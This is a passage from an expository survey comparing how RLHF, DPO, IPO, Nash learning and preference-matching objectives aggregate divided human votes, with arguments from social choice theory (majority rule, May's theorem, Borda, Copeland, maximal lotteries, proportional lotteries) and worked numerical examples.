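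Margin and ratio can rank two victories differently if some voters are indifferent. Suppose that a beats b by 60 to 40, and that c beats d by 25 to 10 while the other 65 voters have no preference. The first victory has the larger margin (20 against 15), but the second has the larger ratio (2.5 against 1.5). This can't happen if every voter ranks all the candidates without ties, because the votes for the two sides then add up to the same total in every contest, and a larger margin always means a larger ratio. Schulze shows that the same holds for any measure that rises with a candidate's support and falls with the opposition.

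Schulze's voting method uses only this order. It compares candidates through chains of victories, where a chain is as strong as its weakest victory, so how much stronger one victory is than another doesn't affect the result. When there are no ties, it elects the same candidate whether victories are measured by margins or by ratios.

Preference training has to add up the strengths of victories over different rivals, then weigh the total against the KL penalty. Both steps depend on how large each strength is. If strength is measured by margin, one 99–1 victory offsets 49 defeats of 51 to 49. If it is measured by the logarithm of the vote ratio, the same victory offsets about 115 of them.

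### When one lopsided victory decides the result

Azar and colleagues' four-response simulation, mentioned in the last section, was meant to show why adding up log-odds might be a mistake. The table gives the percentage of people who prefer each response to each of the others. The averages assume that the pool contains all four responses in equal numbers, and they count a response compared with itself as an even split.

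| Response | Against y1 | Against y2 | Against y3 | Against y4 | Win rate | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | – | 99 | 25 | 25 | 49.75% | 0.60 |
| y2 | 1 | – | 75 | 25 | 37.75% | −1.15 |
| y3 | 75 | 25 | – | 25 | 43.75% | −0.27 |
| y4 | 75 | 75 | 75 | – | 68.75% | 0.82 |

Azar and colleagues report that, at τ = 0.1, IPO picks y4 but DPO picks y1, because y1 beats y2 99 per cent of the time.

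The exact shares do not support that result for DPO. As the last section explained, DPO's optimum also favours y4 if every pair is equally common. Averaging each pair's true log-odds doesn't favour y1 either, since y1's average is 0.60 and y4's is 0.82.

The mechanism they describe is real, but showing it takes a more lopsided majority. If y1's share against y2 rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, y1's average log-odds rise to 1.18 and overtake y4's. Only nine people in a thousand have changed their minds between y1 and y2, and three quarters still prefer y4 to y1. Yet with τ = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all four equally often, y4 falls from 90 per cent of outputs to 3 per cent. Under the plain share, the same change raises y1's win rate from 49.75 to 49.98 per cent, and y4 stays at 78 per cent of outputs.

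This is a good reason to prefer the plain share to an objective that averages true log-odds. It is a weaker reason to prefer IPO to standard RLHF or DPO, because both would rank y4 first before and after the change.

### Win rates depend on the pool

The main weakness of the plain share is that it depends on which rival the model's answer is compared with. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people's favourite colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue is the Condorcet winner, because three of the five prefer it to each of the other colours. But if each colour gets a point whenever one person prefers it to one rival, red has the highest win rate, with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2.

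Blue would have won without green, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Under the plain share with τ = 0.1, training on red and blue alone multiplies the odds of blue against red by 2.7. When green is added as an equal third of the pool, training instead multiplies the odds of red against blue by almost 2. Maura-Rivero and colleagues raise this objection to standard RLHF, which also ranks by win rate. They propose replacing it with maximal lotteries, a method the next section covers.

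The result also depends on how common green is. If red and blue are equally common, red has a higher win rate than blue when green makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and a lower one when green makes up less. The pool often consists of the model's own outputs, so how often the model happens to produce green, which nobody voted on, can determine which colour wins.

Near-duplicates can shift the balance in the same way. If the pool contains three wordings of red, three of blue and one of green, green is a seventh of the pool and blue leads again. Halpern and colleagues note that language models tend to produce many versions of a few basic answers, so the number of versions may depend more on how developers sampled the models than on what people want.

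*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes that adding a response very similar to an existing one should hardly change any score, and proves that the standard Bradley-Terry fit fails this test. In one example, a language model wrote responses to the prompt "Describe Paris" and also played three types of voter, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions featuring romance had the highest average score in the original data, but those featuring art came first after the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions.

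Their remedy is to weight each response by how unusual it is. Each response is a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and its weight is the fraction of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response. In one of their examples, three responses sit at corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the copy and its original share the remaining 0.42. The weighted fit ranks responses by a win rate that uses these weights, and in the Paris example its scores hardly changed when the copies were added. The same weights would work in IPO's regression, in place of each response's frequency in the pool.

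Procaccia and colleagues built the Paris example to expose the problem, and they say it doesn't show how common near-duplicates are in practice. Halpern and colleagues add that the weights depend on the space and distance measure chosen. Developers no longer need to find every duplicate, but they have to decide when two answers count as close.

### Why a widely acceptable answer might deserve to win

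Defenders of win rates can reply that red should win, because everyone ranks it first or second, while two people in five put blue last. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda rule favours an answer that many people find acceptable over one that a narrow majority backs and others strongly oppose. That is attractive in a model that gives everyone the same answer. On this view green is relevant after all. Without it, the votes show only that blue beats red by three to two. With it, they also show that blue's opponents prefer even green to blue, while blue's supporters are fairly content with red.

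But the same votes could arise if green were just a copy of red with a spelling mistake. Everyone would prefer the correct version to the copy, and red's two supporters would rank blue last only because the pool contained two versions of red. Weighting by unusualness might not help. If blue gets half the weight and the two versions of red get a quarter each, red's weighted win rate is 57.5 per cent and blue's is 55, so red still wins. Procaccia and colleagues' guarantee assumes that votes change only gradually between similar responses, which is false when everybody notices a small mistake. The defence of red therefore depends on judging, from something other than the votes, that green is a genuine alternative.

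The classic complaint about the Borda rule, which Halpern and colleagues also report, is that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. On the question about meat, a bland answer might set out both sides without choosing. Suppose everyone ranks it second, behind their own view and ahead of the opposing one. If the three answers are equally common in the pool, its win rate is exactly 50 per cent, compared with 50.7 for the majority's view and 49.3 for the minority's. If the reference model gives each answer a third of the time and τ is 0.1, the trained model gives the majority's view 35.6 per cent of the time, the balanced answer 33.3 and the minority's view 31.1, so being everyone's second choice does not make the balanced answer more frequent. But if one person in ten on each side ranks the balanced answer first and their own side's view second,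 it rises to 45 per cent of outputs, ahead of the majority's view at 29 and the minority's at 26.

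## Letting the majority prevail, however slim

Majority rule would give different results from the plain share in both versions of that example. When everyone ranks the balanced answer second, 51 per cent of people prefer the majority's view to each alternative, so majority rule would give that view every output, compared with 35.6 per cent under the plain share. When one person in ten on each side ranks the balanced answer first, it beats the majority's view by 54 to 46 and the minority's by 56 to 44, so majority rule would give the balanced answer every output. Majority rule can therefore favour a compromise, but it never divides the outputs merely because a vote was close.

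The simplest argument for letting the majority prevail is that it satisfies the most people. If readers hold the same views as the voters, and 60 per cent prefer one of two responses, always giving that response satisfies 60 readers in 100. The plain share with τ = 0.1 gives it 73.1 per cent of the time, which satisfies about 55. On the question about meat, the figures are 51 and just over 50, so always giving the majority's answer satisfies less than one more reader in 100, while the minority never sees the answer it prefers.

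### May's theorem

The best-known defence of majority rule rests on equal treatment. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that only majority rule meets four conditions when a group chooses between two options. In the notation of Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, each vote is 1 for the first option, −1 for the second or 0 for indifference, and the group's decision takes one of the same three values. The conditions are:

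- The rule gives exactly one result for every possible set of votes.
- The result depends on how many people vote each way, whoever they are (anonymity).
- If every voter switches sides, the result switches too (neutrality).
- If an option is winning or tied, and one voter moves towards it while nobody else changes, it wins (positive responsiveness).

A vote on eating meat, with 49 votes for each view and two abstentions, shows why these conditions lead to majority rule. If everyone switched sides, the totals would stay the same, so anonymity requires the same result. But neutrality requires the opposite result, and only a tie satisfies both. If one abstainer now votes for the first view, positive responsiveness means that view wins, and it still wins when the second abstainer joins. The same steps work for any lead. A rule that required 60 per cent would break one of the conditions, because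 calling 51–49 a tie violates positive responsiveness and keeping the existing answer violates neutrality.

But May's theorem allows only a win, a loss or a tie, whereas a model can give each response any fraction of the time. Rules based on the plain share or the log-odds also treat voters alike and responses alike, and one more vote for a response always increases the push towards it. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, point out that once a rule can return probabilities, infinitely many reasonable and fair rules exist even for two options. They add that randomising suits decisions that recur often, such as which song an internet radio station plays next. A model may answer the same question thousands of times, so May's theorem supports majority rule only if the model must, for some separate reason, always answer the same way.

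### Does majority rule protect minorities?

A less familiar democratic argument for majority rule is that it protects the worst-off minority better than a rule requiring a larger majority. Suppose you must choose a voting rule before you know which group you will belong to, and want to limit the worst that could happen to you. The worst case is an outcome that you hate and cannot overturn. A higher quota means you need more allies to overturn it, so raising the quota can only add to the outcomes you might be stuck with. A simple majority is the lowest quota that cannot produce contradictory decisions.

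The argument relies on coalitions re-forming. An excluded group can offer some members of the winning coalition better terms, or trade its votes on minor issues for support on a vital one. Today's losers can therefore expect to win sometimes, and the winners have a reason not to treat them too badly.

None of this happens when developers train a model once on fixed votes. People vote on separate pairs without meeting, so nobody can trade a vote on the email for a vote on meat. After training, no coalition of voters can overturn a result, whatever the quota. The advantage of majority rule therefore disappears, and the same 49 per cent lose each time someone asks the question.

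The argument does carry over in one respect, since a rule that moves the model only when a large majority agrees favours the reference model's answers, even if nobody voted for them. The KL penalty also favours those answers somewhat, because training only shifts the reference model's original odds.

Developers could restore some of the missing protection by retraining regularly on new votes. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose continuous updating as future work, because a model trained once may become outdated as values change, but they warn about abrupt shifts and manipulation. Majority rule makes abrupt shifts more likely. If support for one view on meat fell from 51 to 49 per cent, the sign transform with τ = 0.1 would cut that view from 99.995 per cent of outputs to 0.005 per cent. With the plain share, it would fall from 52.5 per cent to 47.5 per cent.

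### Majorities as evidence of the truth

Majority rule also has an epistemic defence, which treats voters as jurors trying to establish a fact. Suppose that exactly one of two responses is correct, that both were equally likely to be correct before the vote, and that each voter independently picks the correct one with probability c. If h people vote for a response and k vote against it, then

log-odds that the response is correct = (h − k) · log(c/(1 − c))

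This follows because the votes have a probability proportional to cʰ(1 − c)ᵏ if the response is correct and cᵏ(1 − c)ʰ if it is not. The ratio of the first to the second is (c/(1 − c))ʰ⁻ᵏ. *On the significance of the absolute margin* (List, 2004) traces the formula to Condorcet and stresses that it depends only on competence, c, and the absolute margin, h − k, not on the number of voters or the proportion on each side.

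The table assumes c = 0.51. The last column gives the push if a correct answer is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0. This push is (2q − 1)/τ, where q is the probability that the majority is right.

| Votes for the majority's response | Share | Absolute margin | Odds that the majority is right | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 1 | 1.04 to 1 | 0.02/τ |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 20 | 2.2 to 1 | 0.38/τ |
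| 510 of 1,000 | 51% | 20 | 2.2 to 1 | 0.38/τ |
| 99 of 100 | 99% | 98 | 50 to 1 | 0.96/τ |
| 510,000 of 1,000,000 | 51% | 20,000 | more than 10³⁴⁷ to 1 | 1/τ |

A transform that uses only the vote share cannot reproduce this column, because a 51 per cent majority is weak evidence when a thousand people vote and nearly conclusive when a million do. As the number of votes grows, the push approaches that of the sign transform. With three votes, it is close to zero unless voters are much more competent. The jury argument therefore supports majority rule for large electorates, but developers often have only a few votes per pair.

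Defenders of log-odds also treat votes as noisy readings, but they want only a small push on a 51–49 split. They want to estimate how much better one response is than the other, and a million votes split 51–49 give a very precise estimate of a small gap. The jury argument concerns only which response is correct, so it suits a question such as whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol better than it suits a choice between two acceptable emails.

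Even for questions of fact, the calculation depends heavily on voters' errors being independent. Suppose that one question in ten has a misleading feature, such as a confident tone in the wrong answer, that lowers everyone's chance of being right from 51 to 49 per cent. If developers cannot tell which questions these are, the odds that a majority is right can never exceed 9 to 1, however many people vote. With a million votes, developers can almost always tell which way people lean, but not whether a shared mistake made them lean that way. If competence c is below one half, log(c/(1 − c)) is negative, and a larger majority is stronger evidence that the majority is wrong.

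c has no meaning for questions that have no correct answer. Someone who believes in moral facts could still apply the jury formula to the question about meat. They would need a reason to think that people judge moral facts better than chance, and largely independently of their upbringing and of each other.

### Majority-vote labels and the Copeland rule

Developers who collect several votes on a pair and keep only the winner are applying majority rule, whether or not they accept these arguments. In the training data, the winner's share of the vote becomes 1 and the loser's becomes 0, so a response's win rate depends only on how many rivals it beats. Halpern and colleagues explain that because a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by win rate, it then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks them by the number of pairwise contests they win. This moves A ahead of B in the earlier example, where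 A had two narrow wins and B had one lopsided win.

Majority labels also remove the difference between the email and the question about meat, because both now look unanimous. IPO pushes by 0.5/τ on each. With τ = 0.1, the majority's view on meat appears in 99.3 per cent of outputs instead of 52.5, and DPO pushes towards it without limit. A reward model with the penalty described earlier gives the two views a gap of 2.13, about 65 times the gap it would give if trained on the 51–49 split.

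These labels follow the majority of those who voted, who may be only a few people. A panel of three drawn from a population split 51–49 will choose the minority's view 48.5 per cent of the time. If separate panels of three label many similar prompts, only 51.5 per cent of their labels will match the majority's view, and a model that generalises across those prompts again learns from a nearly even split. Small panels exaggerate majorities, but they don't reproduce the sign transform. Panels of three turn a share of p into 3p² − 2p³, so 60 per cent becomes 65 and 80 becomes 90. Even panels of 101 would turn 51 per cent into only about 58.

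*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities and selects Condorcet winners when a single person labels each comparison, though the majority on each pair is then just that person. The win-rate theorem helps to explain this result, because a single vote is always unanimous, so win rates count how many comparisons each option wins.

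The Copeland rule has a further problem, which is that several responses can tie for the most victories. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives such ties as a reason to randomise, using a game to set the probabilities. (It also describes reward-model methods as akin to the Copeland rule. That fits its own example, where every pair is unanimous or tied, but with other shares those methods follow win rates.)

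### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

In this game, two players each choose a mixture of responses. One response is drawn from each mixture, a random person picks the one they prefer, and the player who supplied it wins. A maximal lottery is a mixture that wins at least half the time against every other mixture. A theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928 guarantees that at least one exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, a player who always gives it wins more than half the time against any other choice, so the maximal lottery consists of that response alone. On the question about meat, the maximal lottery always gives the 51 per cent view.

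In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) turned the game into a way of training language models. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which predicts the share of people who prefer one response to another. The language model then competes against an opponent, which in the main version is a blend of the current model and the model at the start of training. The language model earns a higher reward when the preference model favours its response over the opponent's. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing its mixture of responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

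Maura-Rivero and colleagues also compared RLHF with a game-based method on copies of Gemma 2, a small language model, using 2,048 simulated votes about colours. With the five voters from the last section, RLHF led the model to answer red almost every time, while the game-based method led it to answer blue, the Condorcet winner. When the votes formed a cycle, the game-based method led the model to answer each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour.

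Munos and colleagues think that mixing responses when preferences form a cycle better reflects diverse preferences. In one of their examples, 32 per cent of people prefer B to A, 34 per cent prefer A to C, and 34 per cent prefer C to B, and each group is otherwise indifferent. RLHF without a penalty always gives A, while the game gives A and B 34 per cent of the time each and C 32 per cent. If the first group became slightly larger than the other two, RLHF would switch entirely to B, whereas the game's mixture would barely change. But this stability depends on the cycle. With only two responses, the game switches as completely as RLHF when support for one of them falls from 51 to 49 per cent.

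Real elections usually have a Condorcet winner, according to the studies that Brandl and colleagues review. A Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of options grows. In one set of simulations with 15 voters, one existed 98 per cent of the time with three options and 59 per cent with fifty. A prompt can have far more than fifty possible responses, so cycles may be more common in preference training than in elections.

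### Which transforms follow the majority

The payoff in this game is the plain share, but Shi and colleagues also consider other transforms. Their condition for always selecting the Condorcet winner, described earlier, is that Ψ gives every majority at least the value of a tie and every minority less. To see why this is enough, suppose A is the Condorcet winner. A player who always gives A receives at least the value of a tie, whatever the opponent does. Against an opponent who always gives A, every other response receives less than that, so any mixture that includes one does worse than A alone.

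When there is no Condorcet winner, we can still ask that the model choose from the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which each member beats every response outside the group. Shi and colleagues prove that a transform that is continuous at one half guarantees this exactly when it gives minorities less than a tie and also satisfies

Ψ(p) + Ψ(1 − p) = 2Ψ(½)

In words, a victory must gain as much relative to a tie as a defeat of the same size loses. The plain share and log-odds both satisfy this. The sign transform also keeps the model within the Smith set, although it jumps at one half. (The proofs assume that no two different responses are exactly tied.)

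The plain logarithm, Ψ(p) = log p, selects Condorcet winners but fails the second condition, because it penalizes a defeat more than it rewards an equally large victory. Suppose A, B and C beat one another in a cycle by two to one, and each beats D by 51 to 49. The Smith set consists of A, B and C, but the plain logarithm always selects D, because D loses only narrowly.

Without a penalty, a response that beats every rival by 51 to 49 makes up all the outputs under any of these transforms, so the game produces majority rule however hard the transform pushes on 51 per cent relative to 99. The transform matters only when majorities form a cycle. With three responses and a transform that satisfies the equation above, each response then appears in proportion to the strength of the victory between the other two. Suppose A beats B by 51 to 49, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 85 to 15.

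| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share | 21.7% | 76.1% | 2.2% |
| Log-odds | 18.6% | 79.6% | 1.8% |
| Sign of the majority | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Cube of the majority margin | 2.3% | 97.7% | less than 0.01% |

C is rare under every payoff except the sign because A beats B so narrowly. If A lost to B instead, B would beat both A and C and be chosen every time.

### Two axioms that single out plain margins

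Brandl and colleagues prove that only the plain share, or equivalently the majority margin, satisfies two axioms in this game. The first, population-consistency, says that if developers would choose the same mixture for voters in France and for voters in India, they should also be able to choose it for the two groups together. The second, composition-consistency, applies to variants of an answer that every voter ranks next to each other. Adding variants should not change how often the model gives other answers, and the variants should divide their answer's total as they would if they were the only options.

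Cubing the margins preserves composition-consistency but breaks population-consistency when there are four or more options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the characterisation to finite electorates and shows that neither axiom is redundant. Its theorem assumes an unlimited supply of possible options, which is fairly natural for text.

The two axioms also fill the gap that May's theorem left. Brandl and colleagues prove that the axioms, together with technical conditions such as continuity, imply majority rule on any two options, even for rules that are allowed to return probabilities. This is probably the strongest formal argument for having every output follow the preference of a 51 per cent majority.

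The argument depends largely on composition-consistency, which is open to dispute. Suppose half of people say eating meat is wrong and half say it is not, and that the answer "not wrong" has two wordings, A and B. Everyone who supports that answer prefers A, but two thirds of its opponents prefer B, so two thirds of people overall prefer A. A rule that picks a random person's favourite would never give B, but would give it a third of the time if A and B were the only options, so the rule violates the axiom. Someone who favours proportional outputs could reply that people who reject an answer should have no say in how the model words it.

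The protection against duplicates also covers only exact copies. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change a maximal lottery, however similar they are to the original.

### How the KL penalty restores the plain share

In practice, developers keep the KL penalty and charge both players for moving away from the reference model. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes it by a pair of equations in which each player's best mixture depends on the other's. Both players end up with the same mixture, which satisfies

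π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π\*)/τ) / Z

where p(y ≻ π\*) is the win rate of y against the trained model's own outputs. This is the general solution for the plain share, with the trained model itself as the comparison pool.

Suppose that there are two responses and the trained model gives y with probability s. The win rate of y is ½s + p(1 − s), and the win rate of y′ is (1 − p)s + ½(1 − s). Subtracting the second from the first gives

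(p − ½)s + (p − ½)(1 − s) = p − ½

The probability s drops out, so the push is (p − ½)/τ, as it was for the plain share with a fixed pool. With τ = 0.1, Nash learning gives the majority's view on meat 52.5 per cent of the time. Raising that to 99 per cent would require a τ of about 0.002.

With three or more responses, the game and a fixed pool can give different results, and the difference grows as τ falls. The next table uses the earlier example, in which A beats B and C by 51 to 49 and B beats C by 99 to 1. The reference model gives all three responses equally often, and the fixed pool contains equal numbers of each.

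| τ | Plain share with a fixed pool | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A 17%, B 80%, C 3% | A 46%, B 50%, C 4% |
| 0.01 | B nearly 100% | A 73%, B 27% |
| 0.001 | B nearly 100% | A nearly 100% |

Against a fixed pool, B always benefits from its lopsided win over C. In the game, that win matters less as training makes C rarer, and A's narrow lead over B eventually decides the result. At τ = 0.1, however, C still appears often enough to keep B slightly ahead of A, even though a majority prefers A to each of the others.

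## Giving answers in proportion to their support

A parliament that splits 51 to 49 can pass only one law, but a model can divide its answers, because people ask it the same question many times. Defenders of proportionality think that a model that answers the question about meat 10,000 times should give the majority's view about 5,100 times and the minority's about 4,900. This rule sets where the model ends up regardless of its reference, whereas the plain share, log-odds and the sign of the majority each set how far training moves the model from that reference.

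Saunders (2010) defends a political version called lottery voting in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*. Everyone votes, and one vote drawn at random decides the outcome. Every vote is equally likely to be drawn, so each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. An extra vote always improves that chance, so people have no reason to vote for anything but their favourite. The name comes from Amar (1984), who proposed the method for electing legislators.

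### The argument from equal claims

Applied to a model, the argument has four premises:

1. People want the model to give conflicting answers, and neither answer is better from an impartial point of view.
2. Each person has an equal claim to influence what the model says.
3. When equal claims conflict, fairness requires satisfying each side in proportion to its numbers, or giving it a proportional chance if the outcome can't be divided.
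4. The model's answers can be divided.

It follows that a view with 51 per cent support should make up 51 per cent of the answers.

The premise that the outcome can be divided is the easiest to accept. Lottery voting gives each side only a chance of winning in proportion to its support, because a single decision goes entirely one way. A model answering in proportion to support would almost always give the majority's view in between 50 and 52 per cent of 10,000 independent answers.

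The premise about fairness comes from a debate in moral philosophy. In 1977, John Taurek considered a choice between saving one person and saving five others, and suggested tossing a coin to give everyone an equal chance of survival. Thomas Scanlon objected that the extra people in the larger group could reasonably reject a procedure that gave their presence no weight, and concluded that we should save the five. Gregory Kavka had earlier raised the possibility of a weighted lottery, which would give the five a five-in-six chance of being saved. Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, defends this option against Scanlon's criticism.

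In an example that Saunders adapts for democracy, three quarters of a society care only about economic efficiency and one quarter care about beauty. They face four decisions between efficiency and beauty. Majority rule gives all four to the first group. Tossing a coin each time would give the second group two on average, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. It seems fairest to give the first group three decisions and the second group one.

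Proportionality satisfies fewer people overall than majority rule, however. If five people always outvote three over eight decisions, the five get their way 40 times in total and the three never do. Dividing the decisions five to three lowers the total to 34, but everyone gets their way on some of them. Similarly, with a 60 per cent majority, a proportional model satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 readers in 100, while majority rule satisfies 60.

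Saunders thinks this drawback is worth accepting only for a persistent minority, whose members know before each vote that they will lose. If majorities shift from issue to issue, everyone can expect to win more often than not, and majority rule may be better. Whether the 49 per cent on meat are a persistent minority depends on what we count as a decision. They lose each time someone asks if every answer counts as a decision, but only once if every question does, and many of them will be in the majority on other questions.

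The premise about equal claims is harder to apply to models. A law binds everyone who voted on it, but it is less clear that someone who votes on the question about meat has a claim on what a model tells a stranger. A defender could reply that a widely used model influences public opinion, which affects everyone. That makes the argument stronger for moral and political questions than for matters such as the tone of an email.

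Proportionality also looks less attractive when opinion is fragmented. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, imagine 1,500 people in danger, of whom we can save either one group of 500 or any one of 500 separate pairs. Any lottery that gives each person equal influence has a two-thirds chance of saving only two people. Tank and colleagues accept this result and treat saving more people as something lotteries do to a greater or lesser degree. The equivalent for a model is an open-ended question on which 500 people favour one answer and the other 1,000 are split into pairs, each favouring a different answer. Two thirds of the time, a proportional model would give an answer that only two of the 1,500 people favour.

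### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, turned proportionality into a training objective. They start from the same 51–49 split, and point out that a model trained to maximise reward with no penalty would always give the majority's response. Instead, they want what they call preference matching, which gives each response y the probability

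π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(z))

where r is the reward and the sum runs over all possible responses z. With two responses and a Bradley-Terry reward, π(y) is the preference share itself. With more responses, the ratio between any two of them equals the odds of the vote between them.

In the earlier account of the Bradley-Terry model, a voter prefers the response whose clock rings first, and π(y) is the probability that y's clock rings before all the others. If voters' errors are independent in this way, π(y) is also the fraction of people who would pick y as their favourite from the whole list. Lottery voting, which draws one voter at random and uses their favourite, would then choose y with the same probability.

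To find an objective with this solution, Xiao and colleagues add a bonus R(π(y)) to the reward, which depends on how often the model gives the response. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must gain nothing, so

r(y) + d[π·R(π)]/dπ

must be the same for every response. Matching requires r(y) to equal log π(y) plus a constant, so the derivative must equal −log π plus a constant. Integrating gives

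R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The terms with C₁ and C₂ add the same total whatever the model does, so only −log π matters. The average of −log π over the model's outputs is the entropy, which measures how varied the outputs are. Developers should therefore maximise the average reward plus the entropy.

The ordinary KL penalty already contains this entropy term. Subtracting τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the same as adding τ times the entropy and τ times the average of log π_ref(y). So the entropy has the wrong weight unless τ is 1, and the objective also rewards responses that the reference model already favoured.

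With two responses, using log-odds multiplies the reference model's odds by (p/(1 − p))^(1/τ). If τ is 1 and the reference model gives both responses equally often, the trained model gives each response in proportion to its share of the votes. A τ of 0.1 instead raises the odds of the vote to the tenth power. The table shows how often the model gives a response that 60 per cent of people prefer.

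| Reference model gives it | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 86.5% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 99.8% |

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case where the model virtually disregards minority preferences. Their analysis stresses the role of the reference model. If that model gives one response almost no probability, the trained model will too, however people voted. But a small τ can have much the same effect even when the reference model gives both responses equal probability. At τ = 0.1, a view with 30 per cent support then appears about once in 4,800 outputs.

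Xiao and colleagues tested how unevenly real reference models spread probability across responses by sampling two responses to each prompt from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One response was often far more probable than the other, even when the reward model rated them similarly. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments a model generates. If a typical token has a probability of one in five, 20 extra tokens make a response about 100 trillion times less likely.

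### Results of the matching experiments

Adding the entropy bonus directly worked poorly. Xiao and colleagues measured how natural the outputs were by perplexity, which is low when the model gives each successive token a high probability. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity was about 7 after standard RLHF and 2,344 after preference matching, and the outputs no longer read like human text. Nearly all strings of tokens are nonsense, and an objective that rewards variety spreads probability over them.

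They therefore applied the entropy bonus only to responses whose probability under the reference model was above a threshold, and kept the ordinary KL penalty for the rest. To test the result, they compared the model's relative probabilities for two responses to each prompt with the preference shares that the reward model predicted. The average divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

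These are real improvements, but neither model came close to matching. A model that always gave one response from each pair would score 1.57 if that response had only about 21 per cent support. On Llama-2-7B, the method also raised average length from 108 to 254 tokens, perhaps because longer texts are less probable and so earn a larger bonus. It lowered entropy from 1.05 to 0.79, although the bonus was meant to increase it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the outputs on responses that were already likely under the reference model.

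A more basic problem is that the formula counts texts, whereas people care about views. Suppose the majority's view on meat has one wording and the minority's has three, each of which loses to the majority's by 51 to 49. Preference matching gives the four texts probabilities in the ratio 51:49:49:49, so the majority's view makes up only 26 per cent of the answers. Lottery voting would still give it 51 per cent, because adding wordings doesn't change how many voters hold each view.

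### Why a game cannot match shares exactly

The game behind Nash learning can mix responses, but it doesn't give proportional answers when the Bradley-Terry model holds. The response with the highest score then beats every other, so it is the Condorcet winner, and the model gives it every time, whether the game uses the plain share or the log-odds.

Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth transform avoids the problem. They require a payoff whose only equilibrium is the matching distribution, whatever that distribution is. For two different responses, the payoff may depend only on the ratio of their target probabilities, because under Bradley-Terry that ratio is all that can be learned from votes on the pair. Under these conditions, a smooth payoff must also depend on the number of possible responses, which for text is enormous and unknown.

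With exactly two responses, a suitable payoff does exist. A player gains 1 when both players give the same view on meat, loses 49/51 for giving the majority's view against the minority's, and loses 51/49 for the reverse. The player's equilibrium mixture is then 51 to 49. However, the gain for giving the same response would have to be 2 with three responses, and n − 1 with n responses.

The theorem covers the game without a KL penalty, and Shi and colleagues leave open what a penalty would change. By the earlier formulas, if the payoff is log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the opponent's score doesn't affect a player's best choice, so the game with the penalty has the same solution as RLHF. That solution matches the shares when τ is 1 and the reference model is uniform.

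### Several reward models instead of one

A single reward model has to combine the preferences of people with opposed values into one ranking of responses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a small set of reward models, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. Developers then train a separate language model on each reward model, and can pick one at random, with probability equal to its weight, to answer a user.

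Two reward models would almost reproduce the splits in the running examples. One has a weight of 0.51 and favours the majority's view on meat, and the other has a weight of 0.49 and favours the minority's. Both prefer the polite email. Together they match the split on meat exactly and miss the split on the email by one percentage point. Unlike exact matching, this removes the rude reply while keeping both views on meat.

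Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known shares, but Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that a small set can come close. For example, drawing k people at random and using a reward model for each gives an average squared error on a pair of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, this is at most 0.01, or a typical error of ten percentage points or less.

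Developers don't know any individual's full preferences, so Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues trained one reward model on the vote shares, trained each later one on the remaining error, and reweighted the set after each addition. They built sets of eight reward models from Llama-3-8B on four datasets, three with human votes and one with votes simulated from models' scores. On new prompts, sets of two to four often predicted the shares better than any single reward model that picks a winner could, and the gains levelled off at about six.

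That benchmark is easy to beat when votes are close. On a pair that splits 63 to 37, the average majority in one of the datasets, always picking the winner gives a squared error of 0.137. Two equally weighted reward models that always disagree would predict an even split and have an error of only 0.017, without having learned anything about what people want. The result is more informative on the dataset of Reddit summaries, where the average majority was 84 per cent. The reward models also ranked responses differently from one another, but the experiments did not include training the final language models, so they don't show whether the answers users see would be proportional.

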